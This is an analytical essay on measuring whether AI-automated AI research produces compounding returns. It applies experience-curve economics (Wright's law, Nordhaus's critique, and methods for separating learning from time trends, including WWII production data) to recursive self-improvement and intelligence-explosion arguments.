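# Measuring whether automated AI research yields compounding returns, using experience-curve methods

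## What would it mean for automated AI research to have compounding returns?

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, which includes coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. It has compounding returns if the gains it produces raise the rate of further gains while the other inputs, mainly human researchers and computing power, stay the same. Economists also call this self-sustaining acceleration.

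Whether automated AI research has compounding returns affects how much warning people would have before AI becomes much more capable. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, calls compounding acceleration the source of the most troubling scenarios because it would leave researchers and governments little time to notice new capabilities and respond. The workshop participants disagreed about whether AI progress is more likely to speed up or level off.

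Industrial analysts face an older version of this measurement problem. A factory's unit costs fall as it gains experience, but they also fall as the years pass and outside technology improves. Analysts plot unit cost against cumulative output on a graph called an experience curve, then try to work out how much of the fall experience explains. The same problem in AI is separating what AI research contributes to its own progress from what more people, more chips and the passage of time contribute.

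### How developers make a new model

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the developer has the network predict enormous amounts of text piece by piece and adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. In later training, people or automated graders score the model's answers and its attempts at tasks.

A trained model's performance depends on its data, its training compute (the amount of arithmetic used in training) and its algorithms, a loose term for the network's design, the training procedure and many smaller tricks. To find better algorithms, researchers train trial models and see which changes help. These trials use far more compute than the final training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of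 its research compute for final training runs in 2024.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs one unit of compute to reach a level that used to take three, efficiency has tripled. Efficiency has risen quickly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, at predicting text fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

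*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that uses four times the compute with methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. This measure is convenient, but it can mislead because it treats better algorithms and more compute as interchangeable, whereas some algorithms help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues sketch an extreme case in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *T* is training compute. Once *A* exceeds *T*, further algorithmic gains don't raise capability until the developer increases training compute.

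### What AI systems already do

Toner and colleagues divide researchers' work into forming hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. AI took over the coding first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Models also do much of the work on data, including filtering training text and grading answers, which once needed human judgement. One workshop participant had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models.

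AI agents have carried at least one project from hypothesis to result. Anthropic gave a group of them an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours of work. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

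AI models are still weak at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked models for a better next step. Its best model in April 2026 beat the human's choice 64 percent of the time. In a separate set of moments when the human had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time.

### The feedback loop

With better algorithms, a developer can train a more capable model using the same compute. The developer then uses that model for research, often before releasing it to the public. Because the model is more capable than its predecessor, it gets more research done, and some of that research yields still better algorithms for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues call this the core feedback loop.

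The difficulty of research has the opposite effect. People find the easy improvements early, so each further gain in efficiency tends to take more work than the last. Whether returns compound depends on which effect is stronger.

Returns from automated AI research can also fail to compound. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) points out that many agent systems make training or inference more efficient without improving the efficiency of the research process that found those savings. For example, an agent that writes faster code for AI chips lowers the cost of computation but doesn't become a better researcher. The returns compound only if the developer spends the savings on a model that is better at research.

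### Automation, speed-up, acceleration and compounding

*Automation* concerns who does the work. In September 2026, Anthropic gave a figure for the share of its own research led by AI, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. A lab could double this share without making faster progress if the extra output sat in a queue for human review. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes one set of metrics for the extent of automation and another for its effects on progress and oversight. Toner and colleagues, however, count a use of AI as automation only if it accelerates progress.

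A *one-time speed-up* raises the pace of research once, and even a very large one can have a ceiling. Suppose AI does 95 percent of the work in no time at all and humans do the remaining 5 percent at their old speed. Research then runs twenty times as fast, and improving the AI cannot make it any faster unless AI takes over some of that last 5 percent. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never learns to set research directions, the evidence "still implies compounding acceleration". That does not follow from the division of labour alone. Such a lab gets much more research out of its staff, but the gain stops growing once the human work takes up all the remaining time.

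An *observed acceleration* means that capabilities improved faster in one period than in an earlier one, whatever the reason. The evaluation organisation METR found one at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the finding as capabilities progressing about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before.

*Self-sustaining acceleration* is a causal claim. Cunningham and colleagues define it by asking whether, with human labour and compute held fixed, algorithmic efficiency would grow at a higher percentage rate when its level is higher. Efficiency that doubles every year is growing fast by most standards, but its percentage growth rate is constant. For growth to accelerate, the doubling time would have to shrink, for example from twelve months to nine and then to seven.

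### Good's argument

The extreme case is the intelligence explosion, which Cunningham and colleagues define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. A real system would follow that curve only until it hit some limit. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far outdoes any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

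Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose a lab has automated all of its research and has a fixed stock of chips. Suppose also that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency doubles the amount of research its AI systems can do, and that the first doubling takes a year. If each successive doubling needs three times as much research as the one before, the second takes a year and a half, the third takes two and a quarter years, and progress keeps slowing even though no human is involved. If each needs only one and a half times as much, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. The intervals shrink so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Good's premise holds in both cases, which differ only in how fast research gets harder.

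Bottlenecks can also end an acceleration that has begun. AI might greatly improve one part of training while another part, which it cannot improve, comes to account for most of the cost. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for these reasons. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that developers may be unable to scale up the evaluation of new systems quickly enough to keep the loop going. In contrast, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that better software could plausibly outpace diminishing returns even on constant hardware.

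Compounding can begin before AI research is fully automated. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the transition to compounding at the point where a small improvement in AI's research ability yields enough extra progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of research, regardless of the system's level of intelligence.

### Two laboratories

Outsiders cannot hold a lab's inputs fixed to see what happens, so they have to work from a record of its capabilities over time, which is usually short. Suppose two labs score their yearly gains in points, where each point represents the same percentage increase in effective compute. Equal gains every year are then already exponential growth in effective compute.

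| Points gained | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Laboratory B | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

Suppose laboratories A and B each gain 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second. A then continues to gain 20 points a year, while B's yearly gain keeps doubling. After two years, both can truthfully report that progress has doubled, and no statistical method can tell them apart from these numbers. The third year separates them easily, because A gains 20 points and B gains 40. If B instead gained 24 points in the third year and 29 in the fourth, and the measurements could be off by 5 points either way, the third year's results would not distinguish the laboratories and the fourth year's would only begin to.

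In real records, it can be unclear even whether the pace of progress has risen lastingly or progress has jumped once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. Including the company's internal models rules out that reading and leaves a lasting rise in pace. It remains to be determined whether that rise is A's kind or B's.

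The steady pace in A's row is harder to sustain than it looks. As Cotra explains, faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so a lab whose hiring and compute keep growing at their old rates needs more and more help from AI just to hold its new pace. If a tool doubled researchers' output once and never improved again, progress would jump and then slow gradually towards the old pace. A steady 20 points a year may therefore mean that AI's contribution is still growing, though not fast enough to compound.

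Even B's row would not prove compounding, because the other inputs may have changed. Imagine a third lab where AI does no research. In the first year, its training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple, so effective compute grows 9-fold. In the second year, the lab raises more money and increases its training compute 27-fold. Algorithmic efficiency triples again, so effective compute grows 81-fold. That is four triplings instead of two, so the pace of growth doubled, entirely because investors provided more money for compute.

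It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss a real acceleration. Suppose a fourth lab keeps its staff and experiment compute fixed while AI raises the yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency from 3-fold to 9-fold to 27-fold. Over the same three years, a chip shortage cuts the yearly growth in its training compute from 27-fold to 9-fold to 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 81-fold every year, and this constant rate hides the acceleration in algorithmic progress.

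The third lab's case is more complicated because better AI brings in revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop and consider it clearly under way inside AI companies. The resulting acceleration is real, but it depends on growing hardware purchases, so it doesn't meet the narrower condition, which holds compute fixed.

### Elasticity

Economists separate the effects of different inputs by measuring how strongly an output responds to each one. The *elasticity* of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output that a 1 percent change in the input causes, with the other inputs fixed. If 1 percent more experiment compute, with the same staff, produces 0.5 percent more algorithmic improvement per year, the elasticity is 0.5. Because percentages have no units, we can multiply elasticities along a chain of causes, and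 returns compound when their product around the loop exceeds one.

An elasticity is the slope of *Y* against *X* on a graph with logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. It is written ∂log *Y* / ∂log *X*, and for a power function *Y* = *X*^*a* it equals *a* everywhere. Suppose a lab goes from 100 experiment chips to 400, and its output rises from 10 useful improvements a year to 20. The input has doubled twice and the output once, so the elasticity is log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

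That slope is an elasticity only if nothing else changed. If the lab also doubled its research staff between the two measurements, some of the extra improvements came from the added staff, and 0.5 is too high an estimate of the chips' effect. In real histories, several inputs grow at once. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The labs' own use of AI also rose steeply late in the same period.

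## What is an experience curve, and how well does it predict?

An experience curve plots unit cost against cumulative output. T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the classic example in 1936. He compared the cost of each aeroplane with its place in the production sequence, and the relation looked like a straight line on logarithmic axes. His data were thin, and Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that one series stopped short of 150 aircraft and another short of 40. Thompson (2012) points out in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright also avoided the term "learning curve". That term came later, and it implies that learning explains the fall in cost.

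### The power law and the learning rate

A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law. If *c* is the unit cost and *z* is cumulative output, then

*c* = *a* × *z*^(−*b*),

where *a* is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets how steeply costs fall. To see what a doubling of output does, replace *z* with 2*z*. The new cost is 2^(−*b*) times the old one, whatever *z* was. Cost therefore falls by the fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*) with every doubling, and analysts call this fraction the learning rate. Wright's law is the hypothesis that real costs follow this pattern. According to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Wright found that labour hours per airframe fell as the cube root of the aircraft's number in the sequence. That makes *b* one third and the learning rate about 21 percent.

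The first five B-17 bombers of Boeing's wartime production version took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the figure had fallen to 15,316. Mishina fitted the power law to the monthly records and got *b* = 0.472. Since 2^(−0.472) is 0.721, hours fell by 27.9 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. On a curve this steep, if the 1,000th aircraft takes 40,000 hours, the 2,000th takes about 28,800 and the 4,000th about 20,800. But the first saving requires 1,000 more aircraft, and the second requires another 2,000. A plant with constant monthly output therefore improves more and more slowly, and costs fall at a steady yearly rate only if output keeps growing.

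Learning rates vary widely. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey of earlier studies in which the vast majority lay between 5 and 40 percent. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly show no long-run learning. This is hard to reconcile with *The Experience Curve*, in which the consulting firm BCG, which dates its own version of the curve to 1966, wrote that client work had proven the relationship universal.

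Costs can also stop falling. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) found that the cost of building American coal plants fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose for twenty years, partly because of pollution controls. Even if construction became cheaper again, the price of coal would limit how far the price of the electricity could fall. Bottlenecks can end an acceleration in AI research in the same way.

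### Cost as a function of time

The main rival to Wright's law leaves production out. Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, and researchers have since generalised the idea to other technologies. In the generalised Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time:

*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) × e^(−*mt*).

Each technology has its own rate *m*. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that solar modules have become about 10 percent cheaper per year since 1980. Over the same decades, nuclear electricity generally became more expensive, and the price of coal has shown no trend in 150 years. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) uses patent citations to estimate yearly improvement rates for 1,757 fields. The estimates range from 1.9 percent for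 mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8 percent for one kind of network software.

The two laws' forecasts differ when the growth of production changes. If solar manufacturers suddenly expanded faster, costs would fall faster under Wright's law and at the old rate under Moore's. If they stopped making panels, costs would continue to fall only under Moore's law. In practice, cumulative output tends to grow exponentially, and when it does, the two laws give nearly the same forecasts.

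### Forecasting contests

A formula can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six formulas by hindcasting in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). For every possible starting year, they fitted each formula to the data available up to then, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They did this for 62 technologies, from beer to transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each.

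| Hypothesis | What cost depends on | Forecasting result |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative output | Best overall |
| Wright, lagged | Cumulative output a year earlier | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Close behind, somewhat weaker at long range |
| Goddard | Current yearly output | Weaker at short range |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and current output | Weaker at long range |
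| Nordhaus | Cumulative output and time | Large, inconsistent errors |

The differences between the surviving formulas were small, about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. Errors grew steadily with the forecasting horizon. Nagy and colleagues measured them by the square root of the gap between predicted and actual log cost, which rose by about 0.025 per year. (This is not the same as being 2.5 percent further off each year.)

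The failure of the Nordhaus formula matters most for AI, because it is the only one of the six formulas that includes both learning and the passage of time. An analyst would want it to separate the effects of the two. The formula fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the final comparison.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, went on to ask how wide the error bands around a forecast should be. In their version of Wright's law, the change in log cost each year equals a constant times the change in log experience, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year for costs shifts the whole later path. When experience grows steadily, the expected squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead is

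*σ*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*),

where *σ* is the typical size of a yearly shock and *m* is now the number of yearly changes used to fit the curve. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from error in the estimated slope. For a forecast ten years ahead, the bracket equals 30 with five yearly changes and 12.5 with forty. The short record therefore gives error bands about 55 percent wider. The record of compute needed to match GPT-2, which starts in 2019, is close to the short case.

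Lafond and colleagues tested the method on 51 technologies, fitting each curve to six years of data and forecasting up to twenty years ahead. The forecast errors were about as large as their theory predicted, once they allowed for shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next. Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law.

The paper's solar figures show how much uncertainty remains even with 41 years of data. If cumulative production of solar modules keeps growing by about 37 percent a year, the central forecast is that prices will fall to 30 percent of their starting level in ten years. The paper's simplified error formula gives a 95 percent range of about 9 to 97 percent of the starting level. The curve therefore gives good reason to expect cheaper modules, but a price drop of only about 3 percent would still be within that range.

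Both comparisons favour Wright's law in one respect, because the researchers used the true future output, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Lafond and colleagues also warn that their data come from published experience curves, so the sample is probably biased. Different methods can also err in the same direction. The review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a test on six energy technologies in which expert judgement and formulas based on both laws all tended to predict slower cost reductions than occurred.

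### Why costs fall

The most familiar explanation is that workers become faster at a job they repeat. Wright gave this reason and three others: fewer disruptive changes, set-up time spread over more aircraft, and better tooling that let less skilled people do the work. Mishina observes that the list closely matches Adam Smith's account of why dividing labour among specialists makes a workshop more productive. But Smith attributed the gains to the scale of production.

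Scale is how much a factory makes now, and experience is how much it has ever made. When production shrinks, scale falls but experience keeps growing. As Boeing wound down the B-17, labour per aircraft rose from 15,316 hours in August 1944 to 21,357 in December, despite the added experience. In the hindcasts, Goddard's formula, which uses scale alone, did worse than the others at short range but not much worse overall. Nagy and colleagues conclude that both learning and scale contribute.

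Engineers also search for better designs, partly using feedback from the factory floor. Singh and colleagues discuss the idea that inventors make progress by recombining existing ideas, which could explain why improvement is exponential. The speed of improvement may depend on how many parts of a design interact, since changing one part can force changes to others. If suppliers find a cheaper way to make silicon, solar modules also become cheaper, even if the module maker learns nothing.

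Research may explain some of the rest. Lafond and colleagues cite an argument by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen that experience leads a company to expect higher sales, which gives it a reason to invest in research. If they are right, the research lowers costs, and cumulative output is only a rough proxy for that research.

The economist Kenneth Arrow turned these observations into a theory of growth in 1962. Other growth theorists of the time assumed that technology improved with time. Arrow called such trend projections "basically a confession of ignorance" and complained that they gave policymakers nothing to change. In his theory, technology improved with experience instead. He drew on the finding from psychology that people learn by solving new problems and soon stop learning from repetition. He therefore measured experience by cumulative investment, since each new machine gives its users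 new problems to solve. In this theory, learning was a by-product of ordinary business and happened without deliberate research.

*Learning and Forgetting*, a study of aircraft production, found that a company's know-how depreciates over time and that only part of it carries over to the next generation of aircraft. A plain experience curve counts every past unit equally, however old it is.

### From factories to AI research

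An experience curve for AI research replaces cost with the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, and experience with cumulative research effort, *E*. Under Wright's law, this compute falls as *E*^(−*b*). Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed, so it rises as *E*^*b*. It is difficult to decide which data should represent the compute needed and the research effort.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. This gives *b* = 1.07 and a learning rate of 52 percent, which is steeper than most industrial curves. The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent interval for *b* of 0.45 to 2.52, or learning rates of 27 to 83 percent. The paper's efficiency measure gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model, so it is only an approximate guide to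 training efficiency.

The training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019. At the central value, an experience curve would require cumulative research effort to have grown about 450-fold to produce that fall. A generalised Moore's law describes the same fall as a halving about every nine months, without using research effort as a variable.

The factory comparison is strained because research produces ideas, not units. Boeing could build the same bomber thousands of times, adding to both output and experience each time, but researchers can discover a given idea only once. Tadepalli gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, an easy gain that the field has already used up. Ideas also have no natural count, so the translation puts effort on the horizontal axis. Effort is an input, and some of it is wasted when teams work on the same thing in parallel. A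 thousand people working for one year will probably find less than a hundred people working for ten, but both add 1,000 person-years to a simple running total. Arrow's version of experience fits research better than Wright's, since researchers spend their time on new problems.

The closest industrial evidence is discouraging for applying Wright's law to research. Singh and colleagues describe earlier work by Magee and others that measured experience by patents instead of production. Performance kept improving exponentially even in fields where the number of patents did not grow exponentially. This doesn't show that research effort is irrelevant, because patent counts are a crude measure of research and a field can benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. But it does mean the success of Wright's law with aircraft and solar panels is weak support for a similar law about research.

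Knowledge also spreads between laboratories through papers, published models and people who change jobs. Suppose the whole field's cumulative effort grows from 1,000 units to 4,000 while every lab's algorithmic efficiency quadruples. Across the field, *b* is 1. A lab that doubled its own cumulative effort, from 100 units to 200, also became four times as efficient, because it copied the others. An analyst who plotted its efficiency against its own effort would get *b* = 2 and conclude that its research was twice as productive as it really was. The same method would underestimate *b* for a lab that expanded faster than the field. Adding up the effort of all laboratories avoids the problem but leaves only one curve for the entire field, whereas Nagy and colleagues could compare 62 technologies.

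## How can learning from experience be separated from the passage of time?

A single curve is hard to interpret even when the data are perfect, because an experience curve can appear where experience has no effect at all. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, as Lafond and colleagues note in their forecasting paper. Suppose cumulative output *z* grows exponentially at rate *g*, while unit cost *c* falls exponentially at rate *m* for reasons that have nothing to do with output:

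*z*(*t*) = *z*(0) × e^(*gt*) and *c*(*t*) = *c*(0) × e^(−*mt*).

Solving the first equation for time gives *t* = log(*z*/*z*(0)) / *g*. Substituting this into the second gives

*c* = *c*(0) × (*z*/*z*(0))^(−*m*/*g*).

This is exactly Wright's law, with an exponent of *m*/*g*. If cost falls by 7 percent a year while experience grows by 10 percent, the exponent is 0.7. An analyst would report a learning rate of 38 percent, even though experience did nothing to reduce the cost.

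The result requires only that cumulative output grow exponentially, which it usually does. When yearly output grows at a steady rate, the running total soon grows at the same rate, whatever its starting value. A straight experience curve is therefore weak evidence of learning. Stronger evidence would be a curve that stayed straight while production sped up and slowed down, because cost would then be following experience instead of falling at a steady rate over time.

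### How a time trend inflates the slope

In most industries, costs probably fall for both reasons. Let *b* be the true learning exponent and *h* the exogenous time trend, which is the yearly improvement that would have come whatever the industry produced. Cost then falls at the rate *h* + *b* × *g*. An analyst who plots cost against experience alone divides this whole rate by the growth of experience and gets

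(*h* + *b* × *g*) / *g* = *b* + *h*/*g*.

With *h* = 5 percent, *g* = 10 percent and *b* = 0.2, cost falls by 7 percent a year, and the measured slope is 0.7 instead of 0.2. The analyst therefore reports a learning rate of 38 percent per doubling when the true rate is 13 percent.

The error doesn't affect the forecast while experience keeps growing by 10 percent a year, since 0.7 times 10 percent gives the correct 7 percent, but it matters when growth changes. If a subsidy raises the growth of experience to 20 percent, the analyst will forecast that cost falls by 14 percent a year, when it will actually fall by 9 percent. If growth drops to 2 percent, the forecast will be 1.4 percent and the actual decline will be 5.4 percent. In AI research, an inflated exponent would make extra research effort look more productive than it is and exaggerate what automating that effort could achieve.

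The bias is smaller in fields where experience grows quickly. If cumulative research effort tripled every year, *g* would be about 1.1, and an outside trend of 5 percent would add less than 0.05 to the slope. But the outside trend might be much larger in such a field. A trend that doubled efficiency every year would add 0.63 to the slope.

### When falling prices raise demand

Causation can also run from cost to experience. *How useful are learning curves, really?*, from What's New Under the Sun, describes an imaginary solar industry where the price falls by 20 percent every two years no matter what anyone does, and each price cut doubles demand. The industry makes 0.2 megawatts of panels in one two-year period, then 0.4, then 0.8, and its cumulative output goes from 0.4 megawatts to 0.8 to 1.6. Experience doubles each time the price falls by 20 percent, so the data form a perfect experience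 curve. But a government that paid for extra panels to make them cheaper would waste its money, because production doesn't affect the price.

This reverse causation is central to the economist William Nordhaus's critique of experience curves. In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014), he warned against their growing use in energy and climate models. A model that selects technologies by their future cost will favour those with the most exaggerated learning rates.

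Nordhaus's argument needs two equations. Let *p* be the rate at which cost falls, *d* the rate at which demand would grow at constant prices, and *ε* the percentage by which demand rises when the price drops by 1 percent. If prices follow costs, then

*p* = *h* + *b* × *g* and *g* = *d* + *ε* × *p*.

Faster growth of experience lowers cost in the first equation, and lower cost speeds up the growth of experience in the second. Solving them together gives the slope that an analyst would measure:

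*p*/*g* = (*h* + *b* × *d*) / (*d* + *ε* × *h*).

The slope depends on four unknown quantities, but the analyst observes only two growth rates. In an example from Nordhaus's 2011 summary, *ε* = 1, *d* = 4 percent and *h* = 1 percent. The measured slope is then 0.2 even with no learning, and 0.4 if the true exponent is 0.25.

The slope overstates learning as long as *b* × *ε*, the learning exponent times the price elasticity of demand, is less than one. This product is the gain of a feedback loop in which lower prices raise demand, demand adds experience, and experience lowers prices further. If *b* is 0.25, the product stays below one unless demand is extremely sensitive to price, with an elasticity of 4 or more. Above one, the equations have no stable growth rate, for the same reason that AI research would compound if the gain of its own feedback loop exceeded one.

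### Putting both variables in one regression

A regression that includes both experience and time can separate their effects only to the extent that the two moved differently, and in most industries they hardly did. Nordhaus estimated the experience exponent for the productivity of American business from 1948 to 2007, and it rose from 0.278 to 2.149 when he added time to the regression. Cumulative output grew by a little under 4 percent a year, so the second estimate would mean that learning raised productivity by about 8 percent a year while everything else lowered it by about 7.

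Nordhaus then estimated exponents for 34 industries. When he left time out, only four exponents fell in the plausible range between 0 and 0.5. Including time produced exponents that were almost uncorrelated with the first set (a correlation of 0.009). An analyst could therefore get nearly any answer by choosing the specification.

### First differences and volatile output

Nordhaus's productivity data also deviated persistently from the fitted curve. About 89 percent of one year's deviation carried over to the next, so sixty years of data contained far fewer than sixty independent observations. When two series both drift like this, they can look closely related by chance. In a simulation in Thompson's 2012 article on unit cost, cost depends only on time and persistent shocks, and demand responds to price, but the usual regression still produces an apparent effect of experience.

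Economists often try to separate the two by using first differences. They regress each year's change in log cost on that year's change in log experience, and the constant gives the time trend. This assumes that faster growth in experience lowers cost in the same year, so it can miss learning that takes longer. It also fails if experience grows by the same percentage every year, because the regression then cannot divide the average fall in cost between the constant and experience. Lafond and colleagues use first differences in their forecasting paper but leave out the constant, which assigns the whole average decline to experience. They acknowledge that this is not a good way to rule out a spurious relationship.

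Precise estimates require experience to grow unevenly. The standard error of the exponent in such a regression is roughly *σ* / (*s* × √*n*), where *σ* is the typical size of a random cost shock, *s* is the typical variation in the growth of experience, and *n* is the number of years. Suppose cost shocks are about 10 percent and there are ten years of data. If the growth of experience varies by 3 percentage points, the standard error is about 1, which is too large to distinguish an exponent of 0.2 from one of 0.7. If it varies by 30 points, the standard error is about 0.1, which is small enough to distinguish them easily.

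Experience, measured as cumulative output, grows more steadily than output itself, which makes its effect harder to separate from that of time. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) gives an example from the US Army Air Forces, whose monthly procurement growth fluctuated by 4.7 percentage points between 1942 and 1944, while the growth of cumulative procurement fluctuated by only about 0.6 points. The smoothing is weaker when output grows very fast, because recent output then makes up most of the total. By the paper's approximation, the fluctuation in experience growth is about 22 percent of that in output growth when output grows by 10 percent a year, and about 71 percent when output triples every year. The effects of experience and time may therefore be easier to separate in a fast-growing field such as AI research than in a mature industry.

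The fluctuations in production must also have causes unrelated to cost. If a lucky discovery makes a product cheaper and customers buy more of it, cost will fall as experience rises, and an analyst will mistake the discovery's effect for learning.

### Comparing products in the same years

An analyst with data on many products can compare how their costs changed over the same period. Suppose one product's experience grows by 10 percent a year and its cost falls by 7 percent, while another's experience grows by 30 percent and its cost falls by 11 percent. If outside technology helped both equally, the extra 20 points of growth in experience caused the extra 4 points of cost reduction. The exponent is therefore 4/20, or 0.2, and outside technology lowers both costs by 5 percent a year. Economists apply this method to panels of products by estimating a common effect for each year, which removes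 anything that affected all the products equally.

The method fails if outside technology reduced the cost of some products more than others. Suppose it cut the faster-growing product's cost by 9 percent a year instead of 5. That product's total cost decline would be 15 percent a year, and the same calculation would give an exponent of 0.4. This error is likely because rapid outside progress lowers a product's price and so increases its sales.

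In 2006, Papineau compared several renewable energy technologies across countries and found that adding a time trend to the regression greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience. Lafond and colleagues report that Söderholm and Sundqvist found similarly large changes in their 2007 study of renewable energy, though not in every specification.

### Adding research spending

Some of what looks like learning from production may be the result of deliberate research. A two-factor experience curve gives research its own term:

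*c* = *c*(0) × (*z*/*z*(0))^(−*b*) × (*y*/*y*(0))^(−*k*),

where *y* is research spending and *k* is its exponent. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, explain that an analyst who fits a curve with production alone will credit production with the gains from research. They consider this mainly a philosophical issue while spending and output rise together, since the forecasts will still be right. It becomes a practical one when a government has to decide whether to pay for more laboratories or for more wind turbines.

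The two-factor curve assumes that the analyst has listed every important cause and measured each one separately. Ouassou and colleagues report that most studies still use one factor because they lack data for more. Even good data may not help, since research budgets tend to grow along with sales, so the analyst must separate three smooth trends instead of two. In Söderholm and Sundqvist's regressions with research spending, adding a time trend tended to remove the estimated effect of research and leave that of experience fairly stable.

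Research spending in one industry also captures little of the effect of discoveries made elsewhere. Ouassou and colleagues note that much of the past improvement in solar panels came from the semiconductor industry. A two-factor curve for solar panels would attribute those gains to learning, to solar research or to neither, depending on how the trends happened to correlate.

### Instruments

An instrument is a variable that changes experience and has no other effect on cost. For instance, if a foreign government ordered many solar panels for diplomatic reasons, production would rise even though panels had not become cheaper. An analyst could then use only the growth in experience that came from such orders and see whether costs fell faster afterwards.

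Good instruments are rare, so economists sometimes use a variable's own past values, reasoning that this year's cost shock cannot have affected last year's output. But a shock that began last year may have raised last year's output and still be lowering cost this year. Past output is therefore a poor instrument when errors are as persistent as those in Nordhaus's productivity data.

### American production in the Second World War

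Ideally, an experimenter would choose products at random, greatly expand their production, and later cut it back. American military production in the Second World War came fairly close to this. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces bought what the fighting required. An official review in 1943 stated that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price had been one of the criteria for awarding contracts in 1940, but by March 1942 the only criteria were fast delivery, keeping the best factories free for the most difficult products, and choosing firms that needed little new machinery.

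Lafond and colleagues therefore treat wartime demand as largely unaffected by cost. They recognise that an efficient manufacturer could hope for more orders, and that officials choosing between two similar aircraft might have preferred the cheaper one. But most factories were working near full capacity, so the government had little room to pick the cheapest supplier, and it also needed ships, tanks and ammunition.

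Output also rose and fell, which separated experience from time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, and output peaked at 400 a month that September. Production had dropped sharply by the following spring and never returned to the peak. Labour per vehicle kept falling through the slowdown, which is hard to explain by economies of scale. Mishina had found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped growing when the company scaled down production, and so rejected cumulative output as a cause of the savings. Lafond and colleagues report that this finding does not generalise to their data.

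The study uses three datasets. The first has monthly labour hours for 152 products or factories, mostly aircraft plants and some ships and Ford vehicles. The second has the unit costs of 523 military products at two points, one early in the war and one late. The third has monthly contract prices for branches of the War Department. Lafond and colleagues left the Quartermaster branch out of their main analysis of these prices because its prices rose. The branch bought common goods such as clothing, which manufacturers had already been making in large quantities.

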